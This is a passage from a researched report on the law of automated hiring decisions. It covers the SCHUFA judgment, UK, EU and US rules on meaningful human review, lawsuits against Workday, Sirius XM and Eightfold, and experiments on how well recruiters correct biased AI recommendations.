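The CJEU's judgment closed another way around Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies lenders with scores that predict whether people will repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions.

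That left OQ with no one who could explain the refusal. SCHUFA said it hadn't decided anything, and a lender generally doesn't know how the agency calculated a score.

The CJEU held that producing the score could itself be the automated decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and all sides accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, a form of automated evaluation of a person. The remaining condition was that the score significantly affect OQ. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low, and the CJEU concluded that a score with such a "determining role" met the condition. If only the bank's refusal counted, an agency could avoid Article 22 by presenting its score as mere preparation.

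*Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, explains that the CJEU's ruling extends Article 22 to service providers that generate scores for others. But as the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how strongly lenders depend on the scores. A score that lenders often overruled might not count as a decision, and the CJEU didn't say how heavily lenders must rely on a score for it to count as one.

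Recruitment software also produces scores that somebody else acts on. In the invented example where a recruiter opens the top 120 of 1,000 files, the other 880 applicants lose their chance because of their rank. Extending the judgment to them is an inference, because the case was about credit and the sources cited here report no court that has applied it to a ranked list of applicants. Its reasoning does seem to fit, since a low rank excluded all 880 people, an even closer connection than "almost all cases". Like OQ's lender, the recruiter may also be unable to explain the result if the vendor does not disclose how its model works.

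An employer could reasonably reply that a credit score describes one person, whereas a rank depends on who else applied and how many interviews the recruiter can hold. The employer could also reply that the recruiter could have read further down the list. This second reply is weak if she never does, but much stronger if the employer's records show that she regularly opens low-ranked files and invites some of those people to interview. A court would need evidence of her habits, just as the CJEU needed the finding about banks.

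A person did read the files of the top 120 applicants and choose among them, so one vacancy could produce 880 automated decisions and 120 human ones.

It is also unclear whose decision the ranking would be. SCHUFA was a "controller", an organisation that determines why and how it uses personal data. A recruitment vendor that processes applications only on the employer's instructions may not be a controller, in which case the duties under Article 22 would probably stay with the employer.

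### How much involvement is enough

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the change, from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". A UK employer can now usually reject applicants automatically if it has a lawful basis for using their data and provides the safeguards, though tighter limits still apply to sensitive data.

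Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A single click may well not count as meaningful involvement. When employers apply this test, they must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, because a reviewer may find a complex profile hard to explain or challenge. Fit scores are a form of profiling, so this requirement applies to most screening tools.

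The regulator's draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), turns the phrase into a list. The reviewer should:

- review the decision at a point when this can really affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

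The reviewer should apply these criteria to every candidate. Spot checks don't satisfy the ICO, because any decision that nobody checks is still automated. The review has to happen before the employer applies the decision, and the employer should keep a record of how the reviewer was involved.

In one of the ICO's examples of proper involvement, a recruiter goes through all the scores, profiles and interview answers, can also see the candidates' CVs, and then decides who progresses. The tool ranks the candidates, so a ranking doesn't make a decision automated if somebody reads the whole list.

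Formal authority to override a system may not be enough. The EDPS warns that people may hesitate to use it because they fear the consequences if the system's recommendation later proves correct. A recruiter has less discretion than her job description suggests if she has to justify her decisions to her boss only when she disagrees with the system.

The ICO does not count designing the tool as human involvement in a hiring decision. Hiring managers and psychologists may help configure a scoring model, but they do it long before anyone applies, so they can't change the outcome for a particular person. Trading rules, by contrast, depend on this kind of advance judgement.

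The ICO doesn't treat the result of a fixed rule as an automated decision, so an employer can use a knock-out question to reject an applicant with no review and no safeguards, while a rejection based on a score requires one or the other. An employer could avoid this requirement by replacing its scoring model with a set of crude rules, and applicants would not obviously be better off.

California's privacy rules contain a similar test for human involvement, quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output in the decision, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

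The details of the UK test may still change. The ICO opened a consultation on the draft in March 2026, and *AI and recruitment*, a note by the law firm Edwin Coe, said the final version was expected later that year. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions will follow. In May, the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reported evidence that organisations were implementing meaningful human involvement inconsistently, which fits what the regulator had already seen among employers.

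### The reward for a token review

Suppose a law covers only rejections made without human involvement, and an employer wants to reject the 880 applicants whose files nobody has opened. A manager would need about 73 hours to spend five minutes on each file, but less than two and a half hours to glance at each score and click "reject" after ten seconds.

If clicking to confirm the software's decision counts as human involvement, the employer can avoid the law with little effort. Applicants get no real review and lose the rights they would have had if the employer had openly left the decision to the software.

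New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 on 5 July 2023, according to CIO Dive. Employers must get an independent bias audit of their automated hiring tool every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. But these duties apply only when the tool plays a predominant role in the decision. *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, explains that employers can properly consider themselves exempt if they make sure that human managers play that role. In practice, employers decide for themselves whether they are exempt.

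Few employers have published audits. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they knew of as of early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some of the rest may not use such tools for jobs in the city, and others may have concluded that their managers play the predominant role, so an outsider who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company is exempt or in breach.

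*Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, notes that the published audits measure disparate impact only by race and gender. They would not show that a tool rejects older applicants more often.

The city has struggled to find violations. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit concluding that the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations. The city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

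According to the comptroller's notice, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the city had particular trouble with employers that did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. An employer that wrongly claims the exemption will do neither, so it is among the hardest to catch. The city has promised to improve, and some state lawmakers have proposed bills to close the loophole.

California's privacy rules also exempt decisions with human involvement, but they set a higher bar for it. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output without human involvement as the rules define it. People affected by covered technology can opt out in certain contexts and can find out how the business used it. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* confirms that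 the final version kept the exemption.

Lawyers writing in the National Law Review tell businesses that sufficient human involvement lets them avoid "burdensome compliance activities". The advice is accurate, and a client who follows it properly will have trained reviewers who analyse each case. The risk is that a client copies the three requirements into a written procedure but gives reviewers ten seconds per file, which a regulator who reads only the procedure will not notice.

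EU trading rules don't create this incentive. As ESMA reads them, they still apply when a trader authorises every order, so a firm can't avoid the rules by adding a person to approve orders.

### Rules that apply even when a person decides

Colorado's new law comes closer to the trading approach. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace an earlier AI act that regulated "high-risk" systems. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

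The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers a tool if its output "materially influences" an important decision, such as one about a job. The output must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome, and the definition expressly includes constraining, ranking and scoring. The ranking in the invented example would almost certainly qualify, no matter who sent the rejections. A tool that only summarises or organises applications for a person to read is exempt unless it produces a score, ranking or recommendation that influences the result.

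The law firm ZwillGen points out that the law has no blanket exemption for decisions that a person reviews. An employer might still argue that the tool did not materially influence the outcome if its reviewer examined every output alongside the inputs and applied her own judgement. Careful review could therefore take the employer outside the law, though quickly clicking "reject" should not be enough.

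An employer covered by the Colorado law must tell applicants about the tool before using it. Within 30 days of a rejection, it must describe in plain language the decision and the tool's part in it. It must also keep records for at least three years. The tool's developer must give the employer instructions for meaningful human review, where applicable.

Several US rules focus on discriminatory results. Illinois's House Bill 3773, in force since 1 January 2026, bans employers from using AI in a way that discriminates against a protected group, according to The Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026). It also bans using zip codes as a stand-in for a protected characteristic and requires notice when an employer uses AI in a covered decision, including hiring. The law applies to employers with even one employee in the state. Because the ban concerns discrimination,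 a recruiter's approval of an AI tool's choice would not by itself make that choice lawful.

California's employment rules, which are separate from its privacy rules, prohibit employers from using an automated system that discriminates on a protected basis. A test of reaction time, for example, may discriminate against people with certain disabilities. If an employer cites its bias testing as a defence, the quality, efficacy, recency and scope of that testing matter. Another California law, signed in September 2026, covers dismissal and discipline, not hiring.

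Since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut have had to disclose tools that materially influence employment decisions. They also can't defend themselves against a discrimination claim by saying they relied on an AI tool.

The EU's AI Act regulates AI hiring tools and their supervision. It lists as high-risk any AI system intended for recruitment, including systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. A vendor may be able to avoid this classification by arguing that its tool performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if the tool profiles people, as scoring tools do. The Act's duties apply no matter who makes the final decision.

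Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the vendor, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to tell applicants that it is using the system. Yazgan (2026), in *The GDPR and the US Algorithmic Accountability Act*, similarly argues that putting people formally "in charge" is not enough unless they have the knowledge and authority to evaluate the system's output.

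Neither of these AI Act articles requires a person to approve every rejection. An employer could probably satisfy them with trained staff who monitor the tool and can intervene (a human-on-the-loop arrangement). The same employer could still break Article 22 of the GDPR if nobody looked at the individual applicants.

The Act's high-risk list leaves out algorithmic trading, so a bank that uses one AI system to hire traders and another to trade would have these oversight duties only for the hiring system, although RTS 6 would still govern the trading. The omission is understandable if the list is meant to protect individuals from decisions about their lives, and the list also includes the credit scoring of individuals. The EU has postponed the duties for recruitment tools from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and until then applicants have to rely mainly on the GDPR and discrimination law.

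### Asking for a person afterwards

Some of these laws also let a rejected applicant reach a person after the decision. In the UK, an employer that automates rejections must tell applicants about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request, and let them contest the result. The ICO lets employers choose between these safeguards and a proper review of every candidate beforehand.

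Reviewing rejections later, on request, will usually take much less time than reviewing them all in advance. If 5% of the 880 rejected applicants ask for a review, a recruiter has 44 files to read, which takes less than four hours at five minutes each. Reading all 880 would take about 73 hours. The saving depends on most applicants not asking, and the tool will have wrongly rejected some of those who don't. Confident applicants are also more likely to ask than those who assume the software was right.

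Colorado's law sets a fairly demanding standard for the later review. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, the training to review it, and enough information to understand the main factors behind the output. She must consider the available "primary evidence", which in hiring presumably means the application itself, and must not default to the output.

The requirement that a human reviewer use her own judgment is hard to check. If she confirms 43 of a hiring tool's 44 rejections, she may be deferring to the tool or may actually agree with it, so an investigator would want to know how long she spent on each file and what reasons she wrote down.

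The right to a review is also weaker than the definition suggests, because an employer has to offer one only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A large employer could more plausibly call 800 reviews unreasonable than 44. The bill requires the state's attorney general to adopt rules clarifying this part of the law by 1 January 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Rejected applicants can't sue under it, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

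Applicants can ask the employer to correct inaccurate personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. If the software dropped a job from an applicant's résumé, she could have it restored to her record, though the result wouldn't change unless the employer reconsidered her application. The employer has up to 30 days to tell her about the tool's role in the rejection, and by then it may have hired someone else.

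## Liability of the employer and the software vendor

Rejected applicants can't sue under Colorado's new law. An applicant who wants compensation usually has to rely on older laws, mainly anti-discrimination laws, and must first decide whom to sue. The employer rejected her, but a vendor she has never heard of may have supplied the software that scored her.

*Mobley v. Workday* is the main US test of whether a rejected job applicant can sue the software vendor. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

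### How a vendor can count as an employer

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, alleging that its tools put him at a disadvantage because of his race, age and disability. More than 100 employers that used Workday's software had rejected him, but he did not sue them.

The federal laws Mobley relies on cover employers and employment agencies but don't mention software vendors. He argued that Workday was an employment agency, an "indirect employer" or an agent of the employers. A brief from the EEOC (2024), the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported all three theories.

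In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* of 12 July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency. She reasoned that such an agency finds candidates for employers, whereas Mobley had found the jobs himself. But she accepted that Workday could be an employer's agent, and the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. If an employer hands over one of its traditional functions, such as rejecting applicants, whoever performs it can be liable for discriminating in doing so. That was enough for the case to continue, so she did not decide whether Workday was also an indirect employer.

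Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a human agent. In an older case, an appeals court held a company liable as an employer's agent because it administered the employer's retirement benefits using mortality tables that gave men higher payments. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the company could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

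Most software vendors are still safe from liability as an employer's agent. An employer could sort applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and discard everyone over 40, but the spreadsheet's maker would not be its agent, because the program plays no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly do more than apply the employer's criteria by rote, and recommend some candidates and reject others. On this reasoning, the spreadsheet comparison seems to fit a vendor whose product only enforces a knock-out question about work permits, but not one whose model produces fit scores.

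At the hearing, Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knows its tool rejects graduates of historically Black colleges, while the employers using it do not. The lawyer conceded that a claim of intentional discrimination would require the employer to know. Without agent liability, it seemed that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin called this the "very gap" that the agent theory is meant to fill.

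The judge dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday wanted to exclude anyone. Knowing that a tool has a discriminatory effect does not establish intent. His disparate impact claims survived because they require no proof of intent. At this stage a judge assumes that the factual allegations are true, so the ruling meant only that Mobley could sue Workday on this theory.

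### Fifteen thousand applicants and no verdict

On 16 May 2025, Lin granted preliminary certification of a collective action for the age claim, as Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* (2025) reports. The ruling let other applicants receive notice of the suit and choose whether to join. Workday had speculated that the collective might include hundreds of millions of people. According to People of Color in Tech (2026), Lin replied that allegedly widespread discrimination was no basis for denying notice. Workday correctly said that the ruling relied on "allegations, not evidence".

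Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have taken that view, but Lin disagreed. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* dates her order to 6 March 2026. She also dismissed some California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim, but gave the plaintiffs until 27 March to correct them, according to HR Dive. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question. Workday can still appeal on it after a final judgment, so the age claim could fail even if the plaintiffs win at trial.

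Lin issued the next ruling on 22 June 2026. *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* (Miller, 2026) and *Workday Loses Bid to Toss AI Discrimination Suit in California* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) both confirm the date. Some reports give other dates, perhaps because Lin published a tentative view on 27 May and held a hearing on 15 June.

On the main issue, Lin held that California's employment discrimination law could cover applicants who lived and applied for jobs elsewhere, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed and ran its screening tools from its California headquarters. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* explains that she also rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on that of its customers. Under a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, an agent is directly liable for its own part in the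 regulated activity. An applicant therefore doesn't have to prove a case against each employer before holding the vendor liable under the California law.

ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reported after this ruling that a court would hear a class action. That was premature, because Lin had not certified a class and the plaintiffs asked her to do so only in September. *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports their argument that individual suits would be unrealistically expensive and complex. In January, Lin had remarked that evidence indicated the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". This could matter because a court must be satisfied that the lawyers can represent a class adequately.

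By October, more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim. On 10 November, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse certification of the wider classes, which could include millions of applicants. She has scheduled a hearing for 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the age group, its members could still sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Few probably would, since each would have to pay for experts and lawyers to investigate one lost chance of an interview.

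### Why each can blame the other

Workday describes itself in the November filings as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the argument. The suit concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job, and Fetch suggests people who applied in the past. Each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them, and its recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday argues that a court would therefore have to examine each job separately to find out whether the employer had delegated anything.

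The plaintiffs reply that the same screening logic operates across Workday's customers, so a court can decide once whether it discriminates. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* describes this as their main argument. They also alleged in their 2024 complaint that Workday's website advertised "automatically dispositioning" candidates. That is hard to reconcile with a spokesperson's statement to ITPro that the tools don't make hiring decisions, though advertising doesn't prove how employers used them.

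The answer may depend on how many of the files recruiters read. In the invented example where a recruiter opened only 120 of 1,000 files, the employer had in practice delegated the other 880 rejections to the vendor's ranking, whatever its policy said. If a recruiter at another company read all 1,000 files with the same feature switched on, Workday's reply would be much stronger. Such differences support both Workday's claim that customers decide and its claim that 15,000 applicants don't belong in one case.

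Blaming the vendor doesn't remove an employer's liability, even if the employer didn't train the model, doesn't know what the score measures, and bought the product partly because the vendor said it had tested the product for bias. Lin noted that employers cannot escape liability for discrimination by delegating hiring to a third party, and a disparate impact claim doesn't depend on what the employer knew.

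Suppose a vendor's model gives unjustifiably low scores to people over 50, and an employer rejects everyone who scores below 60. Either a better model or a lower pass mark would have let more of the older applicants through. Neither company can defend itself on the grounds that the harm also depended on the other's choice. If the vendor is the employer's agent, both can be liable for the same rejection. EU trading rules are simpler and make the trading firm fully responsible for the software it buys.

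Some applicants sue only the employer. Arshon Harper applied for roughly 150 jobs at the radio company Sirius XM and got none of them. He alleges that the company's screening tool, supplied by iCIMS, used schools, home zip codes and work histories in ways that disadvantaged Black applicants. Mondaq's *Harper v. Sirius XM* notes that he brought the case without a lawyer and that the court had made no factual findings. Suing one employer avoids the dispute over agency and most of the differences between customers. But such a lawsuit can fix hiring at only that company, even if hundreds of others use the same tool.

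Employers can also win these cases. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026), a Law360 article of 20 November, discusses two recent decisions in which employers defeated discrimination claims without a court deciding whether they had used AI. An applicant has to prove more than the use of software. If she can't show discrimination, for example, it may not matter whether software or a person rejected her. The employer then avoids liability, but the applicant may never learn how it screened her application. Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy warn that litigation can still raise questions about the screening process and the employer's account of it.

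### A score as a consumer report

In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, a hiring platform, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 law that regulates credit bureaus and background-check companies. Their legal theory doesn't require them to show discrimination. According to ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026), the central claim in *Kistler v. Eightfold* is that the "Match Score" that ranks candidates is a "consumer report".

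The applicants allege that Eightfold gathered personal data on over a billion workers and scored applicants without telling them or letting them correct errors. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the software labelled people "team player" or "introvert" before a human looked at their applications.

An employer that orders an ordinary background check must tell the applicant and get her written permission. If the report may count against her, the employer must give her a copy and a chance to respond before making a final decision. If it then rejects her, it must notify her. If a match score is a consumer report, the employer must take the same steps for the score. The vendor would also have duties, including getting employers to certify that they comply, as Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*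 (2026) explains.

With these rights, an applicant whose résumé the software misread could see the mistake and dispute it before the rejection became final. The employer could not avoid its duties by having a manager click "reject". Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law* points out that these duties can apply whether a recruiter or a model makes the decision, as long as consumer report data influences it.

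Eightfold denies that it is a consumer reporting agency. It argues in its motion to dismiss that the FCRA doesn't cover software that analyses information applicants provide for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The TechTarget opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* argues that a company selling database software doesn't become a reporting agency just because customers store personal data in it.

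That comparison would be fair if Eightfold's software scored only the résumé the applicant sent. But the complaint alleges that the platform also draws on public professional information and Eightfold's own data sets, which would make Eightfold more like a background-check company. The comparison therefore depends largely on where the data came from and who assembled it. The judge had not ruled on the motion by early October, according to Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late*.

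The applicants in these three suits have to prove quite different things:

| Case | Defendant | What the applicants must prove | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mobley v. Workday* | vendor | Workday acted as the employers' agent, and its tools disproportionately excluded a protected group | hearing on the group claims due on 9 March 2027 |
| *Harper v. Sirius XM* | employer | the employer's screening disproportionately excluded Black applicants, or the employer meant to exclude them | no findings |
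| *Kistler v. Eightfold* | vendor | the score is a consumer report, and the vendor did not meet its duties | motion to dismiss undecided in early October 2026 |

### What the federal retreat changes

The EEOC supported Mobley's case in 2024 but has since stopped pursuing claims of this kind. After President Trump's order against disparate impact claims, the agency reportedly sent staff an internal memo on 15 September 2025 telling them to close all such complaints, according to the National Law Review's *AI-Assisted Hiring Is Here; So Are the Litigation Risks*.

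Title VII remains in force, so applicants can still sue for disparate impact after the EEOC closes their complaints. Less than two weeks after the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion against the federal guidelines, Judge Lin allowed most of the challenged claims against Workday to proceed. States can also enforce their own laws, and California's may cover applicants outside California if the vendor runs its tools from the state, as Workday allegedly does.

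Still, applicants have lost useful help from the EEOC, which can demand an employer's records before anyone files a lawsuit and investigate patterns that no single applicant could see. Private lawyers can do some of this work, but they need a client who suspects that software rejected her and a case valuable enough to justify the cost. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports that employers have faced few suits over their use of these tools, which experts think may be because many applicants don't know about it.

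The retreat also leaves intentional discrimination claims in place, but they are of limited use against a model that nobody designed to discriminate, as the dismissal of Mobley's intent claims shows.

### Who holds the evidence

To belong to the age collective, a person must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" her. Workday's most damaging argument in November was that, for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that this happened. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data that Workday and others handed over did not include it. The expert also declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections.

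Workday also notes that the plaintiffs' written statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is a good reason not to infer that software was involved whenever an applicant hears nothing. But it doesn't show that the features made no difference, since most applicants for most jobs fail. If older applicants reached an interview 5% of the time without the feature and 2% with it, nearly all would report rejection or silence in both cases, even though their chances had fallen by more than half.

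A proper comparison needs each applicant's age, score and result, and a record of whether the feature was on. An applicant normally knows only her own age and perhaps her result. The vendor or the employer has whatever other records were kept. An expert might be able to estimate applicants' ages from their graduation dates, which is how Mobley says the software could have inferred his.

Workday has tested its tools for bias, but the plaintiffs can't see the test data. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the data, because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*). There is a reasonable case for this protection, because a company that had to give its opponents every bad result might stop testing. But Workday tells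 the public that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they don't harm protected groups, and the plaintiffs can't check whether the results support this. If Workday relied on the tests in its defence at trial, it would probably have to disclose them.

### Contracts and the autonomous AI defence

Employers and vendors often decide in advance who pays by including an indemnity clause, in which one party promises to cover certain losses of the other. Suppose a court orders an employer to pay rejected applicants $2m, and the vendor's indemnity is capped at $500,000. The vendor reimburses the employer $500,000, and the employer bears the remaining $1.5m. If the contract excludes losses caused by the employer's own settings, the two may dispute whether the model or the employer's pass mark caused the loss.

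An indemnity clause shifts the expense from one company to the other but, like a broker's disclaimer, leaves the legal duty in place. The applicant didn't sign the contract, so it can't take away her claim against either company. She also still has to be told that a score counted against her. According to Mondaq, the employer owes her its FCRA notices directly, and "no indemnity discharges them".

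An indemnity can also affect how careful each side is. A vendor that must pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to test the model well. An employer with full cover has less reason to ask about those tests, although it controls the pass mark and can see who gets through. It would make sense for each side to pay for harm caused by the part it controls, but that is hard to arrange if neither keeps records showing which part failed.

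In California, neither the employer nor the vendor can defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars that defence for any defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. The law is not specific to hiring, so it could also apply to a dispute over a trading agent.

Under AB 316, a plaintiff still has to prove her claim, and a defendant can still dispute what caused the harm or argue that someone else was at fault. Workday could not defend itself by saying its model acted alone, but it could continue to argue that its customers made the decisions.

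## How well human reviewers correct automated decisions

Workday argues that its customers' recruiters make the hiring decisions, and several hiring laws treat a rejection differently if a person has reviewed it. A review helps a wrongly rejected applicant only if the reviewer notices the tool's mistake. Reviewers also make mistakes, so an organisation needs to know how many errors remain after review.

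### Two rates that decide whether review helps

Suppose a screening tool makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them (10%) wrong. A reviewer checks every decision and corrects 30% of the errors, leaving 70. She also wrongly overturns 2% of the 900 correct decisions, which adds 18 errors. The total is now 88, so her review has lowered the error rate from 10% to 8.8%.

At five minutes per decision, she has spent 83 hours to reduce the number of errors by 12.

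Whether a reviewer improves on an automated tool depends on how many of its errors she catches and how many of its correct decisions she overturns. Suppose the tool makes nine correct decisions for every error, and she catches 30% of the errors but overturns 2% of the correct decisions. She removes more errors than she adds, but because the tool is usually right, even a small increase in wrong overrides matters. If she overturned 3.3% of the correct decisions, she would add about as many errors as she removed.

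The same reviewer is less useful when the tool is better:

| Tool's error rate | Errors in 1,000 decisions | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 60 | 16 | 15.6% |
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 18 | 8.8% |
| 5% | 50 | 15 | 19 | 5.4% |
| 1% | 10 | 3 | 20 | 2.7% |

If the tool's error rate is below 6.25%, this reviewer introduces more errors than she corrects. She might still be worth having if some errors matter more than others. A wrongly rejected applicant loses a chance at a job, while wrongly advancing someone wastes an interview, so an employer might accept a few more wasted interviews to prevent one wrongful rejection.

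A manager can't work out either rate by counting overrides alone. In the 10% example, the reviewer overturned 48 decisions and was right in 30 of those cases. Someone who overturned 48 decisions at random would have the same override count, but would correct about five errors and add about 43, leaving 138 errors. To measure the rates, somebody has to work out the right answer for a sample of decisions, including some that the reviewer confirmed.

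### Following a biased recommendation

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would correct a racially biased hiring tool. They recruited 575 US residents from an online panel and got usable data from 528. Each participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth was plainly unqualified.

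Participants made their first choice without recommendations. In three further rounds, they saw recommendations from a simulated AI. It favoured neither group in one round, moderately favoured one group in another, and in the remaining round recommended every qualified candidate from one group and none from the other. To make the moderate bias realistic, the researchers measured how three language models ranked similar résumés. They also tested the same bias in the opposite direction.

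Because participants chose three people, they had to favour one of the two groups. For high-paid jobs, they favoured the White candidates 49% of the time, both without AI and with neutral recommendations. When a moderately biased AI favoured White candidates about 74% of the time, participants did so 75% of the time. They favoured White candidates 90% of the time when the AI recommended only White candidates, and 9% of the time when it recommended only candidates from the other group. Participants therefore resisted the most extreme recommendations only slightly.

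Participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor were still influenced by them. Their chance of favouring White candidates for high-paid jobs fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-White candidates. Hiring experience made no significant difference.

The experiment probably overstates how easily a recruiter would follow a bad recommendation. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse one. Most participants were not professional recruiters, and none had a stake in the outcome. The researchers discarded the 15% of rounds in which participants picked the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended. They discarded another 429 rounds after finding a mistake in the recommendations shown, which left 1,526.

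But bias is also hardest to catch when candidates are equally good. Choosing a White candidate over an equally qualified Black one is defensible on its own, so a reviewer would find no error to correct. The discrimination appears only when someone counts many such choices.

### Professionals who overruled good advice

In an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, HR and banking professionals were much more willing to overrule an AI, but this did not make them good overseers. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 of these professionals in Italy and Germany in summer 2023 for the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

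The applicants were members of the public who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers and played a game about repaying a loan. Each HR professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire. Their pay depended on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had got right. The bankers chose whom to lend to, and their pay depended on how much the borrower had returned.

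Across three conditions, 460 participants decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the group using it that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

People who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model. The generic model also led participants to discriminate against Italians. Participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, so the warning does not seem to have made them more careful.

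Yet participants followed neither model closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, close to chance. Most would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation. In terms of the review model above, their rate of wrongful overrides was almost certainly far higher than 2%.

The experiment also shows why "error" needs a definition. The generic hiring model was more accurate than the fair one in the researchers' own checks (91% against 85%), and it could use gender and nationality. A reviewer paid only for performance therefore has a reason not to correct that discrimination. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for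 feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

### What recruiters did at Jobindex

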